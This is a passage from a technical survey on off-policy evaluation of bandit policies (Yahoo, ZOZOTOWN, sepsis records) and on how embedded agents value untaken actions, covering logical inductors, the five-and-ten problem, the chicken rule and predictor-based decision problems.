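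Policies that learn were harder to check because Yahoo sometimes forced a story onto the page for business reasons and didn't log it, which changed the actual click rates. So Li and colleagues divided the replayed click rate by the actual one for each of three learners and compared the ratios. If replay treats all learners alike, the ratios should be equal on any given day. Comparing a learner that ignores who the visitor is with one that sorts visitors into 18 groups gave a slope of 1.019, where 1 would be perfect. For a fully personalised learner, the slope was 1.113.

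Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares learners reliably. The first result supports this, but the second suggests an error of about 10%. An error that large could hide a real improvement, since when they replayed three other learners on a different log, the best had a click rate only about 10% above the worst.

### Two policies side by side on ZOZOTOWN

The Yahoo log came from uniformly random choices, which are impractical for most companies. A more typical log comes from an algorithm that favours actions that have worked so far. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides such a log and a way to check estimates made from it.

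For a week in November 2019, the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN used two policies to recommend items, picking one at random for each page view. One policy chose items uniformly at random and the other used Thompson sampling. The log contains about 26 million recommendations from three campaigns. In the campaign with all 80 items, the click rate was 0.35% under random choice and 0.50% under Thompson sampling.

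Saito and colleagues then estimated the random policy's click rate from the Thompson sampling log alone. This resembles the exploring agent's problem because the random policy shows every item equally often, including those that Thompson sampling had come to show only rarely. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for two log sizes. The last method is a doubly robust estimator that gradually shrinks large weights.

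| Estimator | All items, 10,000 rounds | All items, 300,000 rounds | Men's items, 10,000 rounds | Men's items, 300,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.190 | 0.049 | 0.368 | 0.079 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.164 | 0.051 | 0.366 | 0.064 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.077 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.375 | 0.061 |
| Doubly robust, shrunken weights | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.373 | 0.046 |

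With 10,000 rounds, the log contains only about 50 clicks on all items, and the error of IPS is larger than the 0.15-point difference between the two policies. For men's items, every method is off by more than half the true click rate of 0.51%. With 300,000 rounds, the errors are small enough to tell the policies apart.

The direct method has the smallest or nearly the smallest error in the short log, but its error for all items doesn't shrink in the longer log, as one would expect of a biased model. The best estimator therefore depends on how much data the agent has, but an agent that doesn't know the true value can't compute the errors in this table to choose one.

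Automatic tuning is only a partial solution. For all items, the estimator with shrunken weights had an error about 30% higher with the automatically chosen amount of shrinkage than with the best one. A doubly robust version of Switch had exactly the same error as the ordinary doubly robust estimator in every campaign and for both log sizes, apparently because the tuning procedure set the cutoff so high that the estimator never switched. The large advantage Switch had in the simulation by Ma and colleagues didn't appear here.

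*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* used the small ZOZOTOWN sample to estimate the click rate of Thompson sampling from the random policy's log. The direct method's narrow interval missed the true rate, but its midpoint was only about 0.04 points away, whereas the standard error of IPS was about 0.2 points. With 10,000 rounds, the direct method may well give a better single estimate than IPS while greatly understating its possible error. Estimators that shrink large weights gave intervals closer to the direct method's narrow one, and these also missed the true rate. An agent that uses such an interval to decide whether to keep exploring would stop too early.

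### Learners that hardly explore on purpose

An agent can sometimes learn about several actions without any exploration rounds. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, compared learning algorithms on bandit problems made from more than 500 classification datasets. RegCB, which takes the action with the highest reward estimate consistent with the data, performed best overall. A greedy learner, which never explores on purpose, came a close second.

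On the 330 datasets not used for tuning, the greedy learner beat a learner with a fixed exploration rate clearly more often than it lost, by a margin of 54 datasets. RegCB's margin over the greedy learner was only 7 datasets.

Variety among situations can explain this. Suppose each visitor has a feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. A is worth 0.5 for everyone and B is worth 0.5 + 0.3x. The agent correctly assumes that B's value follows a straight line, but after a few unlucky trials it estimates the line as 0.3 + 0.3x. B still looks better than A for visitors with x above about 0.67, so the agent shows them B and earns about 0.75 on average instead of the predicted 0.55. These results raise its estimate of the whole line, so it starts to choose B for other visitors too.

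If every visitor had x = 0, the agent would believe that B was worth 0.3 and never try it again. Varied visitors wouldn't help if the agent believed that the line was 0.1 + 0.3x, because B would then look worse than A for everyone. Bietti and colleagues cite theorems that guarantee enough natural exploration when situations are sufficiently varied, and suggest that random tie-breaking and the noise of learning one example at a time may also have helped.

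The greedy learner's success also depended on details of the experiments. When the researchers recorded losses as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0, which doesn't change the problem, RegCB's margin over it grew from 7 datasets to 64. When they tuned every algorithm separately for each dataset, an algorithm that spreads its choices over several differing policies did best and the greedy learner fell behind. Most of the datasets had only two actions, and no dataset changed over time.

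A greedy learner's log is a poor basis for judging other policies, even when the learner gets high rewards. Once the agent in the example has learned both values, it shows B to everyone with x above 0 and A to everyone else, so B's propensity is 1 for half of the visitors and 0 for the other half. "Always B" is worth 0.5, but the average reward of B's trials is 0.65, because they all come from visitors who like B. IPS gives 0.325, because it assigns B a value of 0 for the other visitors. The straight line gives the right answer, but only because B's value follows the same line among visitors who never see it.

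Bietti and colleagues tested how well each algorithm's log could be used to evaluate other policies by estimating the value of choosing uniformly at random. Logs collected with a fixed exploration rate gave good estimates, especially for large datasets. The greedy learner, RegCB and the algorithm with several policies all got higher rewards, but their logs gave poor estimates. The researchers note that evaluating a uniformly random policy is an extreme task. Still, the result shows the trade-off between regret and accuracy in practice, and they advise companies that want to evaluate many different policies later to keep some uniform exploration.

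Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, propose a method for estimating how actions differ in value from the logs of a deterministic policy. The method compares people just on either side of the line where the policy switches from one action to another, since these people are nearly alike but received different actions. To extend the result to everyone, they assume that the difference in value between two actions is the same in every situation.

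That assumption fails badly for a greedy agent that has learned well, because it switches where the two actions are equally good. In the example, comparing A and B at x = 0 would show no difference, so the method would give "always B" the same estimated earnings as the agent's own policy, 0.575 instead of the true 0.5. The method is more useful for judging small shifts of the line. Narita and colleagues applied it to the online marketplace Mercari, which uses a fixed rule to decide who gets a coupon, and estimated that giving coupons to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

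### Treatment records for sepsis

In medicine, an evaluation often has to cover a sequence of decisions. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, adjust fluids and drugs repeatedly, and researchers have applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for better treatment rules. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains why it is hard to tell from the same records whether such a rule would work.

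If the proposed rule is deterministic, IPS gives a patient zero weight once the doctors depart from it. If the only reward is whether the patient survives, the whole sequence of treatments has to match for the patient to count. If there are ten decisions and the doctors agree with the rule half the time, independently at each one, only one patient in 1,024 counts, or about ten in a hospital database of 10,000. If the doctors agree with the rule 90% of the time, about 35% of patients count, but the rule is then so close to existing practice that it has less room to improve on it.

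Unlike Bing and Yahoo, hospitals don't make choices by a recorded random draw, so researchers have to estimate the propensities. A doctor may have reacted to something missing from the record, so the few patients who match the rule may differ from the others in ways that weighting can't correct. Researchers couldn't detect this by collecting more records of the same kind.

### Where a check is possible

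Recent evaluations still depend on a few kinds of data. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that research on recommendation either converts labelled datasets into artificial logs or runs live experiments. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses converted datasets. The target policy is a classifier trained on 30% of each dataset, and two behaviour policies label the rest. The target policy's true value is known because every example's correct label is known. But the correct label doesn't depend on who guesses it or why, so such a test can't detect whether an action has different results when it is taken to explore than when it is chosen deliberately.

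Real logs with a known answer are still rare, and they come with a fixed set of target policies and a fixed amount of data, according to *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025). The paper therefore uses simulations alongside the ZOZOTOWN log. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses older randomised experiments, including one on email marketing with three groups. Each group received one option throughout, so the data directly show the value of giving everyone that option.

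Simulations are the best way to confirm a rate of convergence, since a researcher can generate 100,000 logs of any length, whereas a company has only one. A researcher can use a real log to check whether an estimate was right about the real world only if someone also ran the target policy. Nobody can tell from the coupon data alone whether Mercari would have earned more under the target policy, and the same holds for a sepsis rule that no hospital has adopted.

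Even a live comparison may not show every effect of adopting a policy. Yahoo's comparison could capture the effect of seeing the same story repeatedly because each visitor was assigned to one policy, but Bing and ZOZOTOWN assigned each page view separately, so their comparisons could not. None of the three could show how advertisers or competitors would respond to a policy used for everyone, because most of what they saw still came from other policies. A company can find that out by adopting the policy everywhere, but then it has no visitors under the old policy for comparison.

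## Proofs about embedded agents and the actions they do not take

An embedded agent can predict its own actions, which the recommendation systems at Yahoo and ZOZOTOWN never had to do. It therefore has to estimate the value of actions that it is nearly certain it won't take.

### A market in mathematical statements

The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, but a reasoner who has the source code and no time to run it is uncertain about the output, just as most of us are about the millionth digit of π. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. "1 + 1 = 2" implies every theorem, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of any theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2.

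*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem with a simulated stock market. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day. A slow theorem prover outputs more theorems every day. The traders are programs whose daily computing time may grow only polynomially with n.

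Suppose the market keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, after risking only a limited sum. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where the possible outcomes are those given by every assignment of truth values still consistent with the published theorems. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

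Traders must also respond continuously to prices. Otherwise, for a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents", traders would all buy below 50 cents and all sell at 50 cents or above, and no price would balance buying and selling. With continuous strategies, some price always does. The algorithm pools the traders into one fund, caps each trader's losses, and searches each day for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing.

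Prices in such a market reflect patterns long before the prover confirms them. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices come to reflect this before anyone could have run the program. If no trader can predict certain far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

### Valuing an action from conditional prices

The agent's own choice in round n is also a mathematical fact, so "the agent takes B" has a price. The agent can then compute a conditional price by dividing the price of "good outcome and B" by the price of "B". For a reward U between 0 and 1, it adds up the prices of statements of the form "U is greater than i/k":

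E(U | B) = (1/k) Σ P(U > i/k | B), for i from 0 to k − 1.

Traders can bet on a conditional price with ordinary shares. If the conditional price is c, a trader buys one share of "good outcome and B" and sells c shares of "B". The sale covers the purchase, so the package costs nothing up front. If the agent takes B, the package pays 1 − c after a good outcome and −c after a bad one. If the agent doesn't take B, all the shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses.

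Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's conditional prices also form a logical inductor, for the original axioms plus the condition. This is reassuring as long as the condition might be true. But if the agent takes A, then "the agent takes B" is refutable, and adding it to the axioms makes them contradictory. No assignment of truth values then satisfies the axioms, so no trader can win or lose, and any prices meet the logical induction criterion.

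### The five-and-ten problem

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how badly this can go in a trivially easy choice. In every round the agent takes either 5 or 10, and its reward is the number divided by 10. It takes the 5 if E(U | 5) is greater than E(U | 10), and otherwise takes the 10. One would expect it to learn to take the 10. But there is a logical inductor with which it takes the 5 for ever:

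1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market.
2. It spends this money on conditional bets that hold E(U | 5) near 0.5, which is correct, and E(U | 10) near 0, which is wrong.
3. The agent compares the two values and takes the 5.
4. The bets on the 5 settle at about the price the trader paid, and the bets on the 10 are off.
5. The trader still has its money and does the same in the next round.

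Honest traders would bet the other way, but they can't accumulate enough money to move the price. A contract that pays $1 if the agent takes the 10 is a bargain at 2 cents, but it never pays because the agent never takes the 10. The market remains a logical inductor throughout, since nobody can profit from a mistake that no outcome exposes.

*Musings on Exploration* compares the wealthy trader to the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter, which can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. In both cases, a belief that starts with a large weight leads the agent to act in ways that keep that belief from being tested.

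In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat discusses how much we should worry about a trader with such convenient wealth. He says the dynamics of logical inductors are too hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider something like a worst case instead. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but calls this a difficult question.

### Proof-based agents and the chicken rule

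Agents that use proofs instead of prices can fall into the same trap. Take an agent that searches for a proof of the statement

S: "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 0.5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0."

The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof of S and the 10 if it doesn't. If it finds a proof, it takes the 5 and gets 0.5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the 10 and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. All of this can be proved within the proof system, so the system proves that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the 5.

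The second half of S is a spurious counterfactual, a claim about an untaken action that is true only because the agent never takes it. The proof contains no error, but the "if" of formal logic is unsuited to asking what the agent would have got by taking the 10.

The usual fix is the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. A consistent proof system can never trigger the rule, because the agent would then make the proved statement false by taking the action. But the rule changes what the system can prove. To show that finding a proof of S leads to taking the 5, the system would now have to show that the chicken rule won't be triggered first. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can do.

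A commenter on Garrabrant's post adds that agents with a halting oracle don't need the rule, because they can check whether a statement is provable. *Musings on Exploration* explains this as implicit exploration. If such an agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that taking the action has wonderful results, since anything follows from a false condition. It would then take the action. With a consistent proof system, this exploration never has to happen, so the agent loses much less than it would in real exploration rounds.

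An agent that could rewrite itself might not keep such a rule. *Musings on Exploration* expects agents to remove explicit exploration steps as they mature. One commenter doubts this, because an agent might see that without the chicken rule it could no longer reason about actions it does not take.

### Settling the simple case without exploration

Eisenstat points out that proofs can also solve this problem for the market-based agent. Suppose that prices must obey the rules of propositional logic and that every statement already proved must cost $1. The definition of the reward makes "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 1" a one-line theorem. A share of "the agent takes the 10 and gets less than 1" must then cost $0. As long as the price of "the agent takes the 10" is above zero, E(U | 10) is therefore exactly 1, however much traders spend to change it. The agent compares 1 with 0.5 and takes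 the 10.

Garrabrant's example is therefore an illustration, and Eisenstat treats it as one. The method is meant for problems where the agent can't, at least with the computing power it has, prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience. For example, a news site can't prove that a headline will attract clicks. In such problems, only bets that settle can correct a false price.

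### How exploration makes the trader pay

In Garrabrant's remedy, the agent checks two prices before it compares rewards. If the price of "the agent takes the 5" is below ε, it takes the 5, and if the price of "the agent takes the 10" is below ε, it takes the 10.

Suppose the agent otherwise prefers the 5. If the price of "takes the 10" stayed below ε, the agent would take the 10 every time, and buyers would collect $1 for almost nothing. If the price stayed above ε, the agent would never take the 10, and sellers would keep what they were paid. The price therefore hovers around ε, and the agent takes the 10 in roughly a fraction ε of rounds, but no trader can predict which ones. This gives an embedded agent the unpredictable exploration it needs without a coin flip.

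The wealthy trader now has a problem. Say it has $1,000 and must sell ten contracts per round to hold E(U | 10) near zero. Each time the agent takes the 10, these contracts cost it nearly $10, so it is broke after about 100 explorations, or 10,000 rounds if ε is 0.01. It could try to prevent the explorations by buying enough shares of "takes the 10" to keep their price above ε, but those shares turn out worthless and it would have to buy more in every round, so this ruins it too. The honest traders then set the price, and the agent switches to the 10. After that it takes the 5 only to explore. (Garrabrant's exact statement is about lower density, so the share of 5s is guaranteed to keep coming back to about ε or less, but it may rise above that in between.)

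Another commenter suggested a simpler fix, in which extra traders bet on every action so that each always has a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat replied that the wealthy trader would still lose no money, because its bets are cancelled unless the agent actually takes the 10. Meulemans and colleagues' grain of uncertainty, which keeps every probability positive, would fail for the same reason.

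The evidence can also come from other agents. In Garrabrant's set-up, each round has its own agent, and later agents are more powerful versions of earlier ones. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* concludes that an agent can learn about a one-off choice by simulating somewhat simpler agents that face the same choice, some of which explore. Each agent then runs a small risk of exploring into something irreversible, and few of them will. But the reply to this comment notes that this doesn't reduce the total amount of exploration.

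### Exploring less and less

With a fixed ε, the agent loses a fraction of its reward forever. It would do better if its exploration rate fell to zero slowly enough that the trader's losses still grew without limit.

Exploring with probability 2^(−n) in round n is too little. The expected number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and even with a true random draw there is a 29% chance that the agent never explores. A trader with enough money survives and keeps the agent taking the 5.

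If the agent explores in round n with probability 1/n, any trader that makes the 10 look bad in every round eventually runs out of money, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, as in the earlier 1/t example. But the trader can choose to interfere only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which contain just 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 explorations on average, however long the agent continues. The agent then keeps taking the 5 in those rounds, though it learns to take the 10 in all the others. Only 20 of the first million rounds are powers of two, so this hardly matters if all rounds are equally important, but it matters a great deal if the largest stakes fall in those rounds.

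The trader can do even better when exploration is pseudorandom. In round 2^k, the agent explores only if the price of "takes the 10" is below 1/2^k, so the trader prevents exploration by buying shares until the price is slightly higher. The shares turn out worthless, but the trader spends only about $2 in total over all the powers of two for each share it needs per round. Replacing 1/n with a slower, easily computed rate of decline doesn't help, because the trader can pick a sparser set of rounds.

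The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often in every set of rounds that a trader could pick out. Traders have limited computing time, so only efficiently computable sets matter, and there is a list of programs that covers them all. Give each such infinite set X a positive weight w(X), with the weights adding up to 1. In round n the agent explores with probability

Σ w(X) X(n),

where X(n) is 1/k if n is the k-th member of X, and 0 if n is not in X.

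For any set X, the agent explores at the k-th member with probability at least w(X)/k. These probabilities sum to infinity, so no trader can interfere in all the rounds of X and stay solvent. The overall exploration rate still tends to zero. Some finite collection of sets has at least 99% of the weight. Each of these sets contributes an amount that tends to zero as n grows, and all the remaining sets together contribute at most 0.01. The same argument works for 99.9% or any other share below 100%. This is called density-zero exploration because the fraction of rounds in which the agent explores tends to zero.

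The table shows the expected number of explorations if they occur at exactly the stated rates. The last row is a toy version of the mixture that puts weight 1/2 on each of only two sets, the set of all rounds and the set of rounds that are powers of two.

| Exploration rate in round n | First million rounds | Powers of two among them | All powers of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.2 | unlimited |
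| 2^(−n) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1/n | 14.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixture of two sets | 9.0 | 2.8 | unlimited |

In the toy mixture, the agent explores with a probability of about 4.6% in round 1,024 and about 0.05% in round 1,023. The expected number of explorations in rounds that are powers of two grows without limit, but so slowly that it reaches ten only at about the 37 millionth such round, whose number has some 11 million digits. The full mixture spreads its weight over infinitely many sets, so most of them get far less exploration than the powers of two get in the toy mixture.

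The whole construction also assumes that no single trial can do lasting harm.

### When results come late

A true random draw would guarantee these explorations, but the agent gets its randomness from market prices, so we still need to prove that the explorations happen. The natural proof is by contradiction. If the explorations stopped, a trader could sell shares of "the agent explores in this round" at about 1/k dollars in the k-th round of some set, and collect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars while hardly ever paying out. The trader would then be exploiting the market, which is impossible when a logical inductor sets the prices.

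The proof has a problem if it takes a long time to find out whether the agent explored. A trader that keeps selling in the meantime builds up an unlimited possible debt, because as far as anyone can prove, every share it has sold might pay $1. Exploitation requires limited losses, so this trader doesn't count as exploiting the market. A more careful trader waits for each result before it sells again. If the delays let it sell only in the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th rounds of the set and so on, it collects just $2 in all. Most proofs about logical inductors can tolerate such waiting because the same opportunity keeps coming back at the same size, but here the opportunity keeps shrinking.

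Slow feedback also causes trouble for logical inductors in other ways. Garrabrant and colleagues consider statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can compute in time. The right price for each statement is 50 cents. But after a million true statements in a row, these prices look far too low on average, and after a long enough false block they look far too high. They prove that the average error does go to zero on any subsequence where traders can work out each result before the market has to price the next statement.

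The same condition removes the difficulty with exploration. If an efficiently computable function bounds how long each result takes, the agent's rounds contain an efficiently computable subset B in which every result arrives before the next member of B comes up. B is in the mixture with some weight w(B), so the market price of exploration at its k-th member is at least about w(B)/k. A trader that sells only in B never has more than one sale outstanding, and it collects at least w(B) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which diverges. This trader would exploit the market if exploration in B ever stopped, so exploration continues forever in B and in any set that contains B.

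### Dividing by a small probability

Even when nothing protects a conditional estimate from correction, it tends to get less accurate as its condition becomes less likely. Suppose the market prices "the agent takes B" at 0.01 and "the agent takes B and gets a reward" at 0.009. The estimated value of B is the second price divided by the first, or 0.9. If the second price is off by 0.001, the estimate becomes 0.8 or 1. If the agent takes B with probability 0.0001, the same error is ten times the number we divide by.

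Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, makes this precise for estimates by programs with limited computing time. The paper begins with a car's number plate, 7614829, and a bet on whether the number is prime. Someone who can't factor it in their head can still note that about one number in 16 of this size is prime and that this one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which puts the probability at roughly 22%. (It is 271 × 28,099.)

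An estimator is optimal in Kosoy's sense if no other polynomial-time estimator has a mean squared error lower by more than an allowance e, which shrinks towards zero in the limit of interest. The theorem on conditional estimates uses a related requirement, which is informally that no fast program can find a pattern in the estimator's errors. Formally, when the error is multiplied by any bounded quantity that a polynomial-time program can compute, the average of the product must be within e of zero.

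Let L be a set of problems that come up with probability α, let 1(L) be 1 for problems in L and 0 for others, and let f be the bounded quantity to estimate. Suppose that

- G is an optimal estimator of 1(L),
- H is an optimal estimator of 1(L) f, which equals f in L and 0 elsewhere.

Then Q = H/G, cut off at the largest size f can have, is an optimal estimator of f for problems in L, with an allowance of e/α instead of e.

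The 1/α comes from a short calculation. Leaving aside the cut-off, which needs a separate argument, QG = H and therefore

1(L) (Q − f) = (H − 1(L) f) − Q (G − 1(L)).

The right side contains only the errors of H and G, and no fast program can find a pattern in either beyond the allowance. The left side is zero outside L, so its average over all problems is α times its average within L. We therefore divide by α to get the average within L, which also multiplies the allowance by 1/α.

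For the exploring agent, L consists of the rounds in which it takes B, and f is the reward. Ignoring constants, an allowance of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.01 if the agent takes B with probability 0.01. If the probability is 0.0001, the bound is 1, which is too loose to constrain a reward between 0 and 1. *Musings on Exploration* uses the theorem to argue that the trouble with untaken actions also affects actions with small positive probability. Density-zero exploration loosens the bound over time unless the allowance shrinks too, and the bound stays useful only if the allowance shrinks faster than the exploration rate.

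The factor resembles the 1/p in the variance of inverse propensity scoring, which is about E[R²]/(np) when p is small. Both apply to squared error and grow tenfold when the action becomes ten times rarer. But the variance is the actual sampling error of one estimator, and it falls as the number of rounds n grows. Kosoy's theorem doesn't involve a sample size, and it limits only how much worse the ratio can be than the best fast estimator, whose own error may be large or small.

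It is also only an upper bound. In the five-and-ten problem with Eisenstat's extra rules, E(U | 10) is exactly right no matter how rarely the agent takes the 10, because the agent can prove what utility it gets from taking the 10. The minimax bounds for a single rare action are stronger in this respect, since they show that without such knowledge every estimator has a large worst-case error.

Another of Kosoy's results is relevant to actions the agent never takes. Suppose it is hard for any fast program to recognise that a problem lies outside L, so that an optimal estimator's probability for L never gets too small. Then any two optimal estimators of f given L nearly agree on average over all problems, including those outside L. In this sense, a bounded reasoner can get a well-defined answer about what would happen if something false were true. An agent that can't tell in advance whether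 it will explore is in a similar position regarding B. The result doesn't help an agent that can easily predict that it won't take B.

### No rates

Earlier sections gave the number of trials needed for an estimate about a single rare action, but the results on logical inductors provide no comparable number. In the example above, the wealthy trader went broke after 100 explorations only because it started with $1,000. With a million times as much money and the same trades, it would last for 100 million explorations, and the definition of a logical inductor puts no limit on the trader's wealth.

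The definition also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero. The same is true for any finite number of days, so an agent that consults the market on a given day has no guarantee about that day's prices.

They leave the relation between computing time and speed of convergence as an open question, but they prove one limit on any answer. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable statement and every margin, a day after which the statement's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the price is ever outside a margin after the day computed for that margin, the statement isn't provable. One of the two searches always succeeds, because the price of an unprovable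 statement settles below $1. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can compute those days. A bound for some narrower class of statements, such as those about a simple agent's rewards, remains possible.

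## Thought experiments in which exploring differs from choosing

The constructions in the previous section keep an embedded agent trying every action, so it eventually corrects false estimates. Garrabrant also gives an example in which the agent's estimates are exact and it still earns only about a tenth of what it could.

### A bonus for predictably taking the 5

In the ordinary five-and-ten problem, the reward depends only on which sum the agent takes. Garrabrant's variant adds a bonus, so the agent gets

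the sum it takes + 100 × the predicted probability that it takes the 5.

(He divides the total by 1,000, which doesn't affect the argument.) The prediction is the price of "the agent takes the 5" in the market that supplies the agent's probabilities. The predictor therefore has exactly the same information as the agent and can't tell whether the agent is about to explore.

Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds by taking one of the two sums with equal probability. In the other rounds, it takes the sum with the higher estimated reward. The table shows what it earns once the market has learned how the agent behaves.

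| Agent's habit | Predicted probability of the 5 | Reward for the 5 | Reward for the 10 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |
| Takes each half the time | 0.50 | 55 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Usually takes the 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |

Taking the 10 pays 5 more than taking the 5 in every row. An agent that usually takes the 10 gets 11 for it and 6 when it explores the 5, so it has no reason to change. An agent that starts by usually taking the 5 gets 104 for it and 109 when it explores the 10, so it switches. The market's prediction then adjusts to the new habit, and the bonus falls from 99 to 1. The agent estimates payoffs as if its action didn't affect the prediction, so the 10 still looks better by 5 even after the bonus falls.

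More exploration doesn't help. Rewards within a row have no noise, so the agent learns both values exactly after trying each sum once. Exploring lets the agent compare the two sums within a row, but its habit determines which row it is in.

This violates the consistency condition, which requires an action to have the same result however the agent came to take it. Taking the 5 gives a reward of 6 when it is a rare surprise and 104 when the agent does it routinely. The agent's reason for taking the 5 affects the reward only through the prediction, which changes if the action is a habit but not if it is a surprise.

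Garrabrant describes the same failure in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that starts by cooperating occasionally defects to explore. The opponent doesn't predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets 5 and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect defection and defects too, which leaves both with about 1. To the agent, the opponent seems to have become less cooperative for unrelated reasons.

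In both examples, exploration misleads the agent because the predictor can't foresee it. If the predictor knew when the agent was going to explore, it would add a bonus of 100 when the agent explored by taking the 5, and nothing when it explored by taking the 10. The agent would then receive 105 for taking the 5 and 10 for taking the 10, so it would learn to take the 5.

### Whether the agent is making a mistake

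Causal decision theory values an action by what it causes. By that standard, the agent is right to take the 10, because the prediction is already made when it acts and taking the 5 would earn it 5 less. The estimate of 6 that exploration gives for taking the 5 is then correct, and the agent that earns 104 was lucky to face a generous predictor.

Evidential decision theory values an action by the reward the agent should expect given that it takes that action. It often disagrees with causal decision theory in Newcomb-like problems, because the choice may be evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Garrabrant's agent follows the evidential rule and still takes the 10. It can look up the prediction in its own market, and learning about its action gives it no further information about that number.

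The argument for taking the 5 depends on comparing policies or whole agents. Demski's essay *coherent care* distinguishes decision theory as advice from decision theory as design. An adviser takes the agent's situation as given and recommends its next action. A designer tests how well each decision procedure does in the problem, and here a procedure that reliably takes the 5 earns about 93 more per round.

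Some philosophers think both answers are right because one identifies the best act and the other the best sort of agent to be. Demski disagrees, arguing that an agent is a collection of related decisions that should fit together. The distinction is still useful for estimation, because the agent's trials correctly identify the best act but provide very little evidence about which habit to have.

### Exploring in view of the predictor

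*Predictable Exploration* (Demski, 2017) proposes that the agent choose its exploration rounds by a rule that others can predict. In Garrabrant's problem, this would let the agent see that predictably choosing 5 yields 105.

Demski finds two problems with this. The first is that the agent's own market can predict the exploration too, and exploration was meant to be unpredictable so that the market would have good estimates for both actions. In a round where the market predicts the 5 with certainty, it has no good estimate for the 10, and vice versa.

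The second problem arises in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. If an agent predictably cooperates, an opponent can safely defect. The agent then learns that cooperating earns 0 and goes back to defecting.

Demski suggests solving the second problem by exploring whole policies instead of single actions. His example is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. If it adds 0.01, then with the payoffs above, an opponent that always defects gets 1.04 on average and one that always cooperates gets 3. An opponent that can tell it is facing NicerBot therefore has a good reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that it benefits from being NicerBot.

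The match isn't quite stable, because an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time gets 3.02. Demski is more worried about two other kinds of opponent. The first also learns from unpredictable exploration. When it cooperates unexpectedly, NicerBot's estimate of it doesn't change, so it sees no benefit and defects. The second defects against NicerBot on purpose and cooperates only with more generous policies. Because the agent learns from how well each policy does, this opponent can train it to be exploitable.

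### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Demski's answer to the first problem is to let an earlier stage of the market make the decision. This stage has had less time to compute, so it can't foresee the exploration and has usable estimates for every option. A predictor with more time can foresee the exploration. But an agent that acted only on the early stage's beliefs would be less intelligent, so the early stage chooses a policy for acting on the beliefs that the later stage will reach.

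The test case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem. A small box contains $1,000. A large box contains $1 million if a predictor expects the agent to take only the large box, and is otherwise empty. The agent may take only the large box or both boxes. The agent has far more computing time than the predictor, so it can work out the prediction before it chooses.

An agent that uses this advantage does badly. Once it knows the prediction, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the large box contains. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole computation, but it has learned that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the large one empty. Exploration makes this worse because an agent that tries taking both boxes when the predictor expects it to take one earns $1,001,000, which teaches it to favor taking both.

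*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) shows how the early stage avoids this problem. It chooses a policy early enough for the predictor to follow, so its choice influences the prediction. It therefore chooses to leave the small box, and gets the $1 million. If the predictor fills the large box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will leave the small one, the early stage can choose a policy that takes both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and gain nearly $50 more on average.

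The method also handles a harder problem that Garrabrant describes. A fair coin gives a bit b that is 0 or 1, which the agent knows and a very powerful predictor doesn't. The agent receives

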